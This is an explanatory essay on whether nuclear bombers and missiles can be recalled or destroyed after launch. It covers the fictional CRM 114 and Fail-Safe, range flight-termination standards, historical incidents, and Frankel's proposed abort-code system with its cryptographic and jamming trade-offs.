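
In *Red Alert* (1958), a novel by the former Royal Air Force officer Peter George, an American general sends a wing of B-52s to attack the Soviet Union. He uses a plan meant for use after an enemy strike has destroyed the government. Each bomber carries a device called the CRM 114, which blocks every radio message that does not begin with a secret group of letters. The general kills himself without revealing the letters, but his executive officer works them out from doodles on a desk pad. The surviving bombers turn back minutes from their targets, except for one that misses the recall because its radio is damaged and narrowly fails to destroy its target.

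The film *Dr. Strangelove* (Kubrick, Southern and George, 1964) keeps the device but changes the ending. The crew dial in the letters O, P and E and switch all the radio receivers through the CRM 114. The Pentagon tries to find the prefix by sending all 17,576 three-letter combinations, which the general in charge expects to take two and a half days, or about 12 seconds each. In the hour or so before the bombers reach their targets, he could try about 300, which gives him less than a 2 per cent chance of recalling them. A Soviet forger would face the same odds, because the device blocks messages from anyone without the code, including the president. The prefix is secure only because transmission is slow, since at ten tries a second anyone could send every combination in half an hour.

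In *Dr. Strangelove*, the correct recall code fails to reach one bomber. A Soviet missile explodes near the plane, and its radio operator thinks the hit set off the CRM 114's self-destruct mechanism, which wrecked the radio. This is the anti-tamper hazard described in the previous section, in which a protective device responds to damage as if it were an intrusion. Thirty of the 34 bombers acknowledge the recall, and the Pentagon wrongly counts the other four as shot down. The war room celebrates while one of the four, unable to receive messages, flies on and drops its bomb.

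The CRM 114 was probably made up. While preparing the film, George told Kubrick that he saw no practical way to show bombers beyond recall without something like it. Some real aircraft radios stayed mute until they received an assigned tone, but that was for the crews' convenience and did not keep messages secret. SAC's crews checked orders themselves. Jay Lacklen, who joined a B-52 base in Maine after serving in Vietnam, describes in *Nuclear War* how crews would open top-secret decoders to validate an attack order. A crew working this way still hears a message that fails the check and may wonder about it, whereas the CRM 114 discards it unheard. But if Ellsberg was right that there was no authenticated stop order, George didn't need a device, because the president couldn't have recalled the bombers even with working radios.

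Princeton University's *Guide to Strategies in Dr. Strangelove* (2004), written for a course on game theory, proposes several repairs. The president could hold an overriding recall code, or the Pentagon could control a second receiver on each aircraft. Either would have defeated the film's rogue general, but would have given Soviet spies another secret to look for. Crews could abandon the mission whenever their CRM 114 radio stopped working. That would have brought the last bomber home, but it would also have let the Soviet Union turn back bombers on an intended attack by damaging their radios. A remotely controlled destruct device would have worked even if the crew could not receive messages, provided the device's own receiver survived. According to the guide, however, an enemy who learned the signal would have a perfect defence, and crews would hate flying with the device.

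### Voice orders in *Fail-Safe*

In *Fail-Safe* (1962), a novel by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, the attack is an accident. An off-course airliner sets off an alert, SAC's bombers fly to their fail-safe points, and an unnoticed electronic fault sends six of them the attack code. Their commander, Colonel Grady, tries to verify the code with Omaha, but Soviet jamming blocks the call. He takes the jamming as a sign of war and heads for Moscow. Later the president reaches him by radio and tells him there is no war. Grady learned in training that a late recall is likely to be a Soviet trick, so he flies on. In the 1964 film, according to TCM's *Fail Safe*, his wife also pleads with him, and he still refuses to turn back.

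Grady's refusal is reasonable given what he believes. Suppose that a crew with a valid attack order thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the order was a mistake. If it was a mistake, the president will certainly call. If it was not, there is one chance in ten that the enemy will broadcast a convincing imitation of him. A crew that hears the president's voice should then put the chance that the recall is genuine at about 1 per cent. Suppose instead that a recall must also carry a code, and that an imitator has one chance in a million of guessing it. If the code is right, the chance that the recall is genuine rises above 99.9 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show why a crew that trusts its attack order has to regard almost any unauthenticated recall as a trick, however much the caller pleads.

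This part of the novel is close to the instructions The Diplomat describes. The electronic fault is harder to believe, because real crews had to decode an attack order and check it. But a valid code can go out by accident, as it did in 1971 when the wrong tape sent a correctly authenticated emergency alert. The biggest departure from the published procedure may be Grady's decision to go on after his call fails. In Time's 1958 account, a crew that received the attack order had to check it with its base and then get a further confirmation before proceeding. Under that rule, Grady would have turned back because of the jamming. It is unclear whether the rule survived into the 1960s, since in the National Security Archive's account of the 1964 checklist, a single execution message releases the bombers.

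On a visit to SAC headquarters near Omaha in 1964, President Johnson picked up the red telephone that could launch the bombers, announced himself and asked for verification. Nothing happened. Officers explained that he should have told all stations to acknowledge at the count of five, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *President Got It Wrong*. Using the wrong wording is less serious than failing an authentication check, but a president trying to stop a war could make the same kind of mistake.

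### The Air Force's objections

Officials and defence experts dismissed *Dr. Strangelove* when it came out. The Diplomat quotes one verdict that it was "impossible on a dozen counts". Columbia Pictures had to open the film with a disclaimer, according to Filmsite's *Dr. Strangelove*. In 1963 and 1964 the Air Force made its own film, *SAC Command Post*, to show that an unauthorised launch could not start a nuclear war. According to Burr, the film explains that bombers would return if their crews received no "go" message, and that a crew could drop its bombs only if its members acted together, starting by authenticating the order. For reasons that remain unclear, the Air Force never showed the film to the public.

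Bombers did turn back if they received no attack order, but that does not rule out what happens in the stories, where the crews have already received what looks like a valid one.

The claim about crews acting together described a rule more than a physical barrier. Burr cites the memoir of B-52 pilot Don Clawson, who wrote that no electronic interlock kept a crew from arming and dropping its weapons. Looking back, Clawson was amazed at the "total reliance" on the crews' integrity.

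Officials were even less accurate when they denied that anyone below the president could order a nuclear attack. The Diplomat quotes a former Pentagon official as saying the idea could not be "further from the truth". In 1956, however, Eisenhower had authorised air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against Soviet bombers, and in 1959 he approved broader instructions for commanders. The plan in *Dr. Strangelove* goes further than these arrangements by giving the power to the commander of a single base, but the film is right that the president had delegated some authority to use nuclear weapons, which the officials denied.

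### What a human crew adds

A bomber crew can notice that an order makes no sense, ask for it again, or decide not to carry it out. In *Dr. Strangelove*, the pilot, Major Kong, suspects a joke, makes sure that the radio operator has the day's code, and asks the base for confirmation. But the rogue general controls the base, so it confirms the order. Asking again can catch a garbled message, but it doesn't help if the same corrupt source answers both times. The Princeton guide suggests requiring confirmation from a different base. That would have stopped the general, though in a real war the second base might already have been destroyed.

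Kong's bombardier then wonders whether the order is a loyalty test. Kong decides that the general would never have sent it unless Washington had already been hit. He and Grady both reason sensibly from what they know but reach the wrong conclusion. A crew over the Arctic learns about the world mainly through its radio, so its judgement is least reliable when the radio link is jammed or controlled by the wrong person.

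A crew's doubts can also stop an attack that the president wants. Lacklen's navigators told him, only half joking, that they had the charts to fly to Rio de Janeiro instead. He imagined climbing to where Soviet radar could detect the bomber and signalling an emergency, hoping a fighter would shoot it down before it reached its target. Military planners would count such a crew as a failure. US Strategic Command, SAC's successor, measures the probability that crews will receive a valid message and do everything necessary "to commit a nuclear weapon when directed", according to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026). Under that measure, refusing a mistaken order counts as a failure, just as missing the message because of a broken radio does.

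Human discretion could also lead a bomber to fly past the point where it should have turned back for lack of an attack order. Ellsberg visited an air base at Kunsan in South Korea, where a major commanded ten single-seat aircraft, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb. The base was so close to enemy territory that the major's orders forbade him to launch the aircraft on positive control. He told Ellsberg that he would launch them anyway if he thought they were in danger. The aircraft were supposed to circle at a rendezvous and come home if no attack order arrived, but they could be out of radio contact within minutes.

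Ellsberg asked what would happen if the alarm was false and no order came. The major thought the pilots would come back, or "most of them" would. Even if each of ten pilots had a 99 per cent chance of turning round, there would be almost a one in ten chance that at least one would go on to bomb a target. The major said that if one did, "they might as well all go".

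## Why can test missiles be destroyed in flight when armed nuclear missiles cannot?

A ballistic missile has no crew to turn it round, so stopping one after launch takes equipment installed beforehand. The US Air Force installs this equipment for tests but leaves it off missiles that carry warheads, so nobody could stop an armed missile launched by mistake. Keller's *Boeing to help Air Force keep Minuteman III ICBM guidance systems* reports that about three times a year the Air Force picks a deployed Minuteman III at random, ships it to Vandenberg in California, removes the nuclear warheads and fits a test kit. The kit radios back data during the flight and lets staff on the ground destroy the missile if it performs badly or goes off course.

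### How a range destroys a missile

A test range destroys a missile to protect people who live or work near its flight path. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) sets common rules for US test ranges. Under them, a flight that goes wrong ends roughly like this:

1. *Arming.* Before launch, engineers switch on the termination system and arm it. They normally do this before they arm the circuits that ignite the engines, so the missile does not leave the ground without a working means of destroying it.
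2. *Tracking.* The range follows the missile by radar, satellite navigation or the missile's own motion sensors, and the missile radios back data on its condition.
3. *Safety limits.* Range staff have already decided which areas to protect. Debris must stay out of those areas even in the worst winds, so the officer has to act while the missile is still some way short of them.
4. *Decision.* A range safety officer judges whether the missile is about to become dangerous. Range staff operate the console, and the missile's owner may not trigger the system without their approval.
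5. *Command.* The range transmits "arm" and then "terminate". The receiver ignores a "terminate" that does not follow an "arm".
6. *Destruction.* On a solid-fuel missile such as the Minuteman, explosive charges break open the motor casings, which releases the pressure and ends the thrust. A liquid-fuel rocket may shut its engine valves or rupture its tanks, and a drone may move its control surfaces so that it can no longer glide. Nobody can reverse the action once it starts.

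An encrypted radio receiver must act within a thousandth of a second of getting a complete command, or within a tenth of a second if it first has to pick up the signal.

The whole destruct system must work at least 999 times in 1,000, and engineers must be 95 per cent confident of that figure. Showing this by blowing up missiles would take about 3,000 successful attempts in a row, or a thousand years of Minuteman tests even if every test ended in destruction. The Council therefore accepts detailed design rules and tests of the individual parts. For example, a missile usually carries two receivers with separate batteries and cables, mounted well apart. If each set failed three times in a hundred, both would fail on fewer than one flight in 1,000, as long as nothing damaged the two together. The command signal must also be about 16 times as strong as the receiver needs, over 95 per cent of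 the directions from which it might arrive.

These rules are stricter about missed stops than about false ones. No single fault may disable the termination system, but the Council allows a single fault that could trigger it by mistake, provided it endangers nobody and the missile's owner formally accepts the risk of losing the flight. This makes sense on a range, where a missed stop could kill people in a nearby town and a false stop usually destroys only the missile.

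For the same reason, some test vehicles destroy themselves if they lose contact with the range. The receiver monitors a routine signal and triggers the charges if the signal is lost for longer than a set time. Engineers can connect the two receivers so that neither acts until both have lost the signal. This prevents one broken receiver from ending a good flight, but a jammer could still end it by blocking the signal to both.

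### Protection against interference

The range standard deals mainly with friendly interference. NASA engineers had worried that military radars would drown out the new encrypted link. Its receivers must now keep working through radar-like bursts a billion times stronger than a faint command, which they can do because the bursts are present only about a tenth of the time. The general requirement is much weaker, since a receiver has to reject only interfering signals with less than 80 per cent of the real signal's power. An enemy transmitter close to the missile's path could easily exceed that.

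Encryption is not universal either. The 2025 standard still covers older receivers that respond to combinations of tones. A NASA summary, *Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)*, describes these older systems as secure but not encrypted. In the standard sequence, tones A and C arm the system, and replacing C with B destroys the vehicle. These systems may be adequate on a guarded range in peacetime, but an enemy who learned the tones and had a powerful enough transmitter could destroy a missile in flight.

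Some vehicles don't use the radio link. Instead, an onboard computer compares the vehicle's position with stored limits and ends the flight if the vehicle crosses them or flies erratically. The computer needs at least two independent sources of tracking data, with no gap longer than three seconds. The Council lets it replace the command link only with specific approval for each mission, vehicle and range. Such a system receives no commands that anyone could forge or jam, although an enemy might still interfere with its satellite navigation.

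However, an onboard computer of this kind would not stop a nuclear missile launched by mistake, because the missile would be flying on its intended course. A range safety officer has the same limitation, since the officer also judges the flight path. A commander recalling a nuclear missile has to judge whether the order to launch it was right.

### The Snark and the Global Hawk

On 5 December 1956 the Air Force launched a Snark from Cape Canaveral in Florida on a test flight. The Snark was a winged, jet-powered missile designed to carry a nuclear warhead between continents. The missile strayed off course. Range staff sent the command to destroy it, but it kept flying and disappeared towards Brazil, where a farmer reportedly found wreckage in the early 1980s.

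The attempt to destroy the missile failed on a friendly range, with no enemy jamming the signal. Because the wreckage was lost in the jungle, engineers had little chance of finding out whether the command never arrived, the receiver rejected it or the charges did not fire. A working loss-of-contact device would have ended the flight once the missile left the transmitter's range. But the fault that made the command fail might also have disabled that device, which is why current rules require separate batteries, cables and receivers.

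The Global Hawk drone crashed in 1999 after it received a termination command that a team at another range was testing. Requiring "arm" before "terminate" protects against a burst of noise or a single wrong command, but not against a complete sequence meant for a different aircraft, which is what the other team sent. The current standard gives an example in which five vehicles share the same "terminate" tones but each has its own "arm" tones. Separate "arm" tones would have helped if the two ranges had agreed on who used which, but they had not even coordinated their frequencies.

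### The 2018 Boeing contract

In July 2018 the Air Force awarded Boeing $15.5 million to develop a new flight termination receiver. Don't Bank on the Bomb, a campaign against investment in companies that make nuclear weapons, described the contract as a project to let intercontinental missiles self-destruct after launch. It worried that launch crews would become careless if they thought they could call a missile back. If this description were right, the United States would have begun fitting its armed missiles with a device it had left off them for 60 years.

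The contract was almost certainly for test flights. The campaign's footnote gives the contract number, and HigherGov's *FA821415C0001*, the procurement record for that contract, lists the termination work under a programme called Flight Test, Telemetry, and Termination. The programme replaces ageing equipment that the Minuteman III carries only on test flights. One purpose is to meet the safety requirements of the 30th Space Wing, the unit that ran the Vandenberg range, which would not apply to a missile fired in war from a silo in Montana.

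HigherGov's list of announcements omits the July award, so the link is based on the shared contract number and the type of equipment. Other evidence supports it. In November 2018, UPI reported a $70.5 million change to an existing Boeing contract for the same test programme, covering flight termination receivers among other items. Boeing (2006) had already announced a contract for similar hardware as part of the Minuteman flight test programme. A later production order, in Defense Daily's *Contract Award the Boeing Co Layton Utah 20951344*, again lists "command destruct capabilities" as equipment for test launches, with work due to finish in April 2030.

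The programme also suggests how hard it is to add a destruct system to an existing missile. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Boeing to Overhaul ICBM Testing* reported an initial award of $110 million in 2015, with the work due by August 2019. In July 2024 the Air Force was still awarding money for development, which it then expected to end in December 2025. In between, it paid for changes to the receiver, cables, antenna tests and weight. The announced awards total roughly $340 million, although some may overlap and some of the money paid for equipment that sends back flight data. Although destroying a missile by radio is an old technique, developing a version for armed missiles would still be a large project.

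### General Power's objection

SAC, which ran the land-based missiles as well as the bombers, thought a destruct system would make its weapons too easy to sabotage. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) quotes the argument from Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control*. General Thomas Power, who led SAC from 1957 to 1964, warned that a recall or self-destruct device would create a "potential for knowledge agents to 'dud'" the weapon. He seems to have meant people with inside knowledge, such as a disloyal officer or a spy. Schlosser adds that SAC kept destruct charges off its operational missiles because it feared the Soviet Union might find a way to detonate all the charges in flight.

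Power's insider already has the real code, so better cryptography would not answer this objection. Protection would have to come from dividing the code among several people or places.

The number of missiles at risk from a single fault or stolen code matters more than the reliability of any one destruct system. The United States keeps about 400 intercontinental missiles in silos. If one destruct system in 1,000 went off by mistake, and these faults were independent, launching the whole force would lose less than half a missile on average, too little to change a war plan. But a single stolen code that worked on every missile could destroy all 400. Power's objection is therefore strong against a common code or design flaw, but weak against destruct receivers in general. A test range hardly faces this problem, because it flies few missiles at a time and has no enemy trying to save a target.

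Military officers also objected that extra equipment can break. Frankel, the physicist who proposed an abort code for missiles, found that retired submarine commanders disliked the idea mainly because it would make their weapons more complex and less reliable. They disliked PALs, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, even more. If forced to choose, they somewhat preferred a system that could destroy a missile after launch, because it would not interfere with a commander's ability to fire.

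It is hard to tell how carefully anyone tested these objections. Frankel searched the archives of the Air Force and several defence contractors, and talked to programme managers at the Pentagon and elsewhere. He found no official study of controls after launch, and former senior officials who would have known of one could not point to one. He may have missed a classified study, and his search ended in 1990. Still, the United States appears to have settled the question by military judgement when cryptography was much weaker. Power left SAC more than a decade before cryptographers published the first digital signature schemes. Allen and Levin, a retired Marine general and a technology executive, argue that officials have underestimated how well modern methods could protect such a link.

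Fitting the test kit to armed missiles would not be enough, because the kit is most useful while the motors are burning, when breaking the casings makes the missile fall short of its target. Allen and Levin put this phase at about five minutes of a half-hour flight. Afterwards the warheads coast, and destroying an empty motor behind them would not change where they land. Frankel thought the existing test equipment could destroy a missile during those first minutes, but doubted that leaders could detect a distant launch, decide that it was wrong and send the order in time. To destroy a warhead later in the flight, engineers would have to put a receiver and a means of destruction in the re-entry vehicle, the shell that carries each warhead. The range standard's rules for re-entry vehicles exclude warheads, so they offer little guidance on how to do this.

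### Controls that end at launch

The United States relies on controls that prevent a wrongful launch rather than on a way to stop missiles in flight. It first put permissive action links (PALs) on nuclear weapons overseas in the 1960s. By then, according to Frankel, it had 20,000 weapons. He noted that as late as 1990, the thousands of nuclear weapons on US naval vessels had no PALs and depended on human procedures. Submarine missiles now need an unlock code too.

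Each of these controls acts on something that has to happen before the missile leaves, and none of them can affect it afterwards:

| Control | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| PAL or other unlock code | Keeps anyone without the code from arming or launching the weapon | The crew has already entered the code |
| Two-person rule | Keeps one officer from launching alone | Both officers have already acted |
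| Launch inhibition | Lets another control centre block a launch | The missile has left the silo equipment that obeys the order |
| Manual locks and safing pins | Keep the missile from firing, for instance during maintenance | Crews removed them before the launch |
| Trajectory sensors | Keep the warhead from arming until it senses the motion of a real flight | A mistaken launch produces the same motion as an intended one |

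People disagree about how much protection this gives. The physicist Frank von Hippel wrote in 2024 that there were backup systems to make sure missiles launch when ordered, but none to deal with a mistaken or unauthorised launch. Costlow (2024), in *A Challenge to Von Hippel's Essay on ICBMs*, replied that there were many such systems. Every launch control centre and the airborne command post can send an "inhibit launch" order to the silos. The Air Force also assigns teams to look for ways somebody might launch a missile without authority, and its software rules make it much easier to inhibit a launch than to enable one.

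Costlow is right about unauthorised launches. If two officers in one centre tried to fire a missile on their own, crews elsewhere could see the attempt and block it. But the controls he cites would do little to prevent a mistaken launch ordered by the president. If a warning system wrongly reports an attack and the president responds, the codes are genuine and both officers in each centre turn their keys. The other crews have received the same valid instructions, so they have no reason to send an inhibit order, and the missiles launch even though every control has worked as designed. Von Hippel's claim was too broad, but it holds in this case.

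New technology has improved control over missiles before launch, but not after it. According to ExchangeMonitor's *Boeing to Deliver New Minuteman III Crypto Units Starting This Year* (2020), Boeing was building cryptographic hardware that would let the Air Force update the launch codes at all 450 silos remotely, with the last units due by 2023. Cancelling an unlock code that a president no longer wants crews to have can take up to a day. The new hardware should shorten that delay, but it would not affect a missile already launched with the old code.

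### The duty to stop a stray weapon

Under Article 2 of the Accidents Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 30 September 1971, each side must notify the other at once of an accident that might detonate one of its nuclear weapons and risk a war. As Frankel quotes it, the owner must also make every effort to "render harmless or destroy such weapon" before it does any damage, although neither country's missiles were equipped to do this.

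Frankel thought it remarkable that, two decades after this promise, the United States still had not built a way to destroy an armed missile in flight. He found no sign that later meetings had changed the wording. He also found that many American arms control specialists had forgotten the clause or paid it little attention, and that the US government's summary of the agreement omitted it.

The text does not clearly oblige either country to install new equipment. It requires effort after an accident, and a government with no destruct system could say that it had done all it could. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, wrote in 1980 that the agreement created an obligation to make "every feasible effort" to keep accidents from causing a nuclear war. The feasible options in the half hour after a launch depend on equipment built years before. Frankel's reading fits the purpose of the clause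 better, since a country's promise to destroy a stray weapon is worth little if it has chosen not to have the means to do so. But the narrower reading fits the words, and both governments' behaviour implied it.

Once a missile is in flight, notification is therefore the main duty its owner can still carry out. A warning would not stop the missile, but it might persuade the other side not to retaliate and might give people near the target a few minutes to take shelter.

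India and Pakistan, which are not parties to that agreement, faced a milder version of the problem on 9 March 2022. India accidentally launched a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile it developed with Russia, which came down near Mian Channu in Pakistan. The missile killed nobody, and Pakistan's military said it carried no live warhead. India acknowledged the launch two days later, after Pakistan had announced it. The Indian defence ministry blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance. An air force inquiry later found that officers had departed from standard procedures, and in August the government dismissed three of them.

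Pakistan's foreign ministry asked why India had not told it immediately, whether the missile had a self-destruct mechanism and, if so, why it had not worked. Neither India's first statement nor the defence minister's account to parliament the following week mentioned such a mechanism. It is therefore unclear whether somebody tried to destroy the missile and failed, or whether the missile had no receiver for such an order. The flight lasted only a few minutes, so even with a working destruct link, the crew would have had little time to realise what had happened, reach somebody with the authority to destroy the missile and send the command.

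## Could a missile carry an abort code that an enemy could not use?

Designers can fairly easily give a missile an abort code that an enemy could not guess, but keeping an enemy from stealing the code and making sure that the real code gets through are harder. Frankel published a detailed design in 1990 and called it a destructive action link, or DAL, by analogy with the permissive action link that locks a weapon before launch. Others use the name destruct-after-launch system.

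An incident on 10 January 1984 shows how little anyone could do without such a link. According to War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*, a glitch in a Minuteman III's guidance computer produced a warning that the missile was starting to launch itself. The missile was aimed at Russia and carried three warheads, and security forces rushed to park a truck on the silo lid. The officer in charge later denied that there had been a real risk, but nobody could have stopped the missile if it had left the silo.

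### Frankel's design

Frankel's system would work in five steps:

1. *Detect the launch.* Radar at the missile field, sensors near the silo or circuits in the launch control centre show that a missile has left. Early-warning satellites also pick up the heat of its exhaust. A cruise missile is too cool for the satellites, so it would carry a small transmitter to announce its launch, after a delay that hides where it came from.
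2. *Alert a control centre.* The report goes to an abort centre near the missile field or higher in the chain of command.
3. *Decide.* Only people with the authority to order a launch may decide that one was wrong. At lower levels, different people must operate the launch and abort controls. If the president delegates the power to launch, the power to abort goes with it.
4. *Send the code.* The centre transmits a secret random number, and satellites relay it to the missile.
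5. *Destroy the warhead and inform the country in its path.* That country learns the missile's position, timing and course, so that it can check the result.

Satellites alone would be a poor basis for the first step. Borja reports that US early-warning satellites register about 8,000 infrared events a year, of which only 200 are missile launches. Sensors at the silo would show whether one of the country's own missiles had launched. Frankel thought that in 1990 the United States could detect only some of its own launches quickly enough, but he saw no technical obstacle to detecting them all.

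Frankel calculated how much power the radio link would need, to show that it was practical. He assumed a satellite in geosynchronous orbit, 42,000 kilometres from the Earth's centre. It would send 50 codes of 32 bits each and repeat each code six times, for a total of 9,600 bits. He allowed ten minutes for this but left the channel silent for nine-tenths of that time, so the satellite would send 160 bits a second while transmitting.

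The electronics in any receiver produce some noise, and a faster signal needs a wider band of frequencies, which lets in more of it. At 160 bits a second and a temperature of 300 kelvin (27°C), the noise *N* is about 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ watts. Frankel required a signal 100 times stronger, with a factor of ten for reliable reception and another ten for losses. The transmitter power is then

*P* = 100 × *N* × 4π*R*² ÷ (*G* × *A*),

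where *R* is the distance of 42,000 kilometres. *G* is the satellite antenna's gain, the factor by which it concentrates the signal towards the Earth. For a dish 40 centimetres across, *G* is 158. *A* is the effective area of the missile's antenna, about eight square centimetres. The answer is 12 watts, roughly the power of an LED light bulb. Sending separate codes to all 400 American silo missiles in the same ten minutes would take about 93 watts. Frankel concluded that the main costs would be launching the satellites and fitting antennas and receivers to the re-entry vehicles.

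### Proving that the warhead is gone

The cheapest and simplest abort would disarm the warhead by radio. But a disarmed warhead looks the same on radar as a live one, so the country in its path might retaliate anyway. Frankel therefore wanted an abort that that country could verify.

One option was to blow up the re-entry vehicle with conventional explosives, either an added charge or the explosive already inside the warhead. The blast would have to be large enough to show on radar. Frankel saw that an attacker could fake the vehicle's destruction with an explosion that left the warhead intact and on course.

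His other option was to detonate the nuclear warhead itself, at very low yield, near the top of its flight. Satellites could detect the X-rays, which would prove that the weapon had gone off. To keep the yield low, designers could make the warhead's first stage explode inefficiently, or shut the valve that supplies it with tritium, a gas that boosts the explosion.

This would be hard to fake, but it has serious drawbacks. A nuclear explosion in space can damage satellites, and a country already tracking an incoming missile might mistake the explosion for an attempt to blind its radars. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water also forbids other nuclear explosions there. A false stop would also become more dangerous, because an enemy with a stolen code could set off a nuclear explosion.

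Cruise missiles are easier to abort than ballistic missiles. An abort code could instruct the missile's onboard computer to disarm the weapon, turn towards an ocean or the North Pole, climb until radar can detect it and switch on a beacon. Frankel expected this to need much less redesign than a ballistic missile's re-entry vehicle would, and to reduce the cruise missile's range only slightly. Since a long-range cruise missile flies for hours, its commanders would also have more time to discover a mistake.

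### Guessing the code and using up the tries

If the receiver accepts 100 tries, an enemy's chance of guessing a 32-bit code is 100/2³², or about 2.3 in 100 million. An enemy who made 100 guesses against each of 400 missiles would have about one chance in 100,000 of stopping at least one.

Frankel limited the number of tries because a computer might broadcast every combination in a few seconds. But the receiver he assumed in his power estimate could not accept codes that fast. At 160 bits a second, each code takes a fifth of a second, so testing every combination would take 27 years. The receiver could test only 9,000 codes during a half-hour flight, which would give an enemy about a two-in-a-million chance of success even without a limit on tries.

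The limit also makes it possible to lock out the real code. Someone who wanted the missile to reach its target could send 100 wrong codes in 20 seconds, after which the receiver would ignore the right one. Headquarters might also do this by accident. Frankel's example broadcast contains 300 transmissions, and each missile would receive the codes meant for the others. If headquarters sent each code six times before moving on to the next, the receivers still waiting for their own codes would reach the limit during the 17th code, and those 33 missiles would fly on.

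Frankel's timing rules solve part of this problem. The receiver would be open only at certain times, for a certain period and on a certain frequency, and the real code might be placed among blank or unrelated bits. Headquarters would change these details from time to time. If each missile had its own listening period, codes for other missiles would not count against its limit, and most of an enemy's wrong codes would arrive while the receiver was closed.

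An enemy who transmitted continuously on every likely frequency would still reach a receiver that opened only at scheduled times, and a rogue officer might know the schedule. The schedule would also delay genuine aborts. If the receiver opened for one minute in every five, a commander might have to wait four minutes, a large part of the time available.

A longer code would work better than a limit on tries. If the code had 64 bits and tries were unlimited, an enemy could make 4,500 guesses in half an hour and would have about one chance in four million billion of success. The satellite would need about 24 watts instead of 12. An enemy could still interfere with the real code by sending wrong ones, but the receiver would work again as soon as the enemy stopped.

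### Who would want to block an abort?

Frankel's power estimate accounts for the receiver's own noise but not for jamming. His satellite is so far away that a transmitter 3,000 kilometres from the missile could match its signal with no more than about ten watts, even with an antenna that transmits equally in all directions. The missile antenna he chose receives from almost every direction, which helps a jammer as much as it helps the satellite. A stronger satellite signal would help. Spreading the signal over a wide band in a secret pattern would also help, because a jammer would then have to spread its power too. But a jammer 3,000 kilometres away would still have an advantage of about 200 to one from distance alone.

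Jamming the abort signal is a lesser concern, because the country best placed to do it is the target, which wants the abort to succeed. The target would be more tempted to trigger an abort during an intended attack. *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* (Futter, 2016) reports that senior US defence officials were considering cyberattacks on enemy missiles and command systems as part of missile defence. An enemy's abort codes would be an obvious target for such attacks.

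Someone who launched a missile without authority would want to block the abort, and so might a third country that hoped to start a war between two others. A rogue officer is unlikely to have a jammer under the missile's flight path, but may have had access to the missile before launch. Disconnecting an antenna or storing the wrong code would block an abort more reliably than jamming.

Frankel's rule that different people should control launching and aborting makes this harder. So does his plan for the control centre to contact each missile in its silo periodically and check its abort circuit. Neither measure would catch sabotage just before launch by someone with access to both systems.

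### Changing the code

Frankel wanted to change the abort codes periodically, in case a spy had learned them. The missile would generate a new random code and send it to the control centre over a line that an enemy might be tapping. To protect it, the missile would combine the code with a one-time pad, a random key of the same length that both ends hold and use only once. His example uses six bits:

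| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| New abort code | 0 1 1 0 1 0 |
| Secret key at the missile | 1 1 0 1 1 0 |
| Number sent over the line | 0 1 0 0 1 1 |
| Same key at the control centre | 1 1 0 1 1 0 |
| Code recovered | 0 1 1 0 1 0 |

Frankel's example writes 1 where two bits match and 0 where they differ. He calls this operation "exclusive or" (XOR), but it is the complement, XNOR. XOR gives 1 where the bits differ and would have sent 101100. The scheme still works, because applying either operation twice with the same key restores the original code.

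An eavesdropper who intercepts 010011 learns nothing about the code, because each of the 64 possible codes would produce that number with some key. But this protection lasts only if nobody reuses the key. If the enemy later learned that the code had been 011010, they could combine it with the intercepted number to find the key, then use the key to recover any other code sent with it. Storing a new 32-bit key for every day of ten years would take only about 15 kilobytes per missile.

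The pad hides the code but does not authenticate it. If someone with access to the line flips the last bit, the control centre will receive 010010 and recover 011011, which is wrong by one digit, and a later attempt to stop the missile will fail. The saboteur would not need to know the code or the key. An authentication tag on the message would expose the change, as would a check that both ends held the same code.

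### Espionage and the disable code

Frankel accepted that nothing could eliminate the risk of espionage. A spy at one missile field could steal only the codes kept there, which would affect a small part of the arsenal. Higher in the chain of command, more codes would be kept in one place. The president has to keep the launch codes nearby, because an attack might cut off any distant store. Frankel argued that abort codes are different, because a president would probably need them when there was no all-out war and communications still worked. Headquarters could therefore keep them in groups at separate protected sites, or split each code among several sites.

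McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, told Frankel that this might not be enough: "The President would want to be told that there is no risk." Frankel proposed a second secret number, the disable code, which would permanently switch off the abort receiver, with no way to switch it back on remotely. The receivers would stay on in peacetime and during a crisis. Once the president had irrevocably decided on war, the control centre would send the disable code, either before the launch order or after the launch.

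| Situation | Receiver on | Receiver disabled |
|---|---|---|
| A rogue officer launches a missile | Commanders can stop it | Nobody can stop it |
| The president orders a launch by mistake | Commanders can stop it | Nobody can stop it |
| The president orders an intended attack and the enemy has stolen the abort code | The enemy can stop it | Nobody can stop it |

The disable code turns off the missile's receiver, which protects an intended attack but makes recall impossible. The arrangement works well against a rogue launch, because the president has not decided on war and the receiver is still on. It does not help a president who sends the disable code and then discovers that the decision to go to war rested on a mistake.

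Frankel said that the control centre should not send the disable code if the president had launched on warning, before any enemy warhead had landed. Withholding the code keeps recall available when a mistake is most likely. But if the warning was correct, an enemy with stolen codes could destroy the retaliatory missiles in flight, the danger the disable code was meant to remove.

If the receivers are still on after launch, the enemy could also jam the disable code for long enough to send the stolen abort codes. Sending the disable code by cable while the missiles are in their silos would prevent this, but it would also rule out any recall.

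Deciding who should hold the disable codes is similarly difficult. An officer who held both launch and disable codes could fire a missile that nobody could stop. Frankel suggested keeping the disable codes at a high level even if lower commanders received the power to launch, so that a control centre could still destroy a missile launched through a misunderstanding. But if an attack destroyed the high-level headquarters, the surviving commanders could not disable their missiles' receivers before retaliating.

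Frankel concluded that there was no scientific, cryptographic or logical basis for rejecting abort systems on grounds of national security. He was right about guessed codes, but his answer to stolen codes is weaker, because a president cannot have both complete protection from them and the ability to recall a missile. However, the disable code lets the president choose between the two during a crisis, knowing the situation, instead of leaving the choice to engineers years earlier.

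### Allen and Levin's one-way link

Allen and Levin revived the idea in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in September 2024. They want the Pentagon to include it in Sentinel, the planned replacement for the Minuteman III. The missile would receive signals but send none. Crews would program its signals, codes and disarming procedure just before launch, so an enemy who had studied the electronics would not know the codes.

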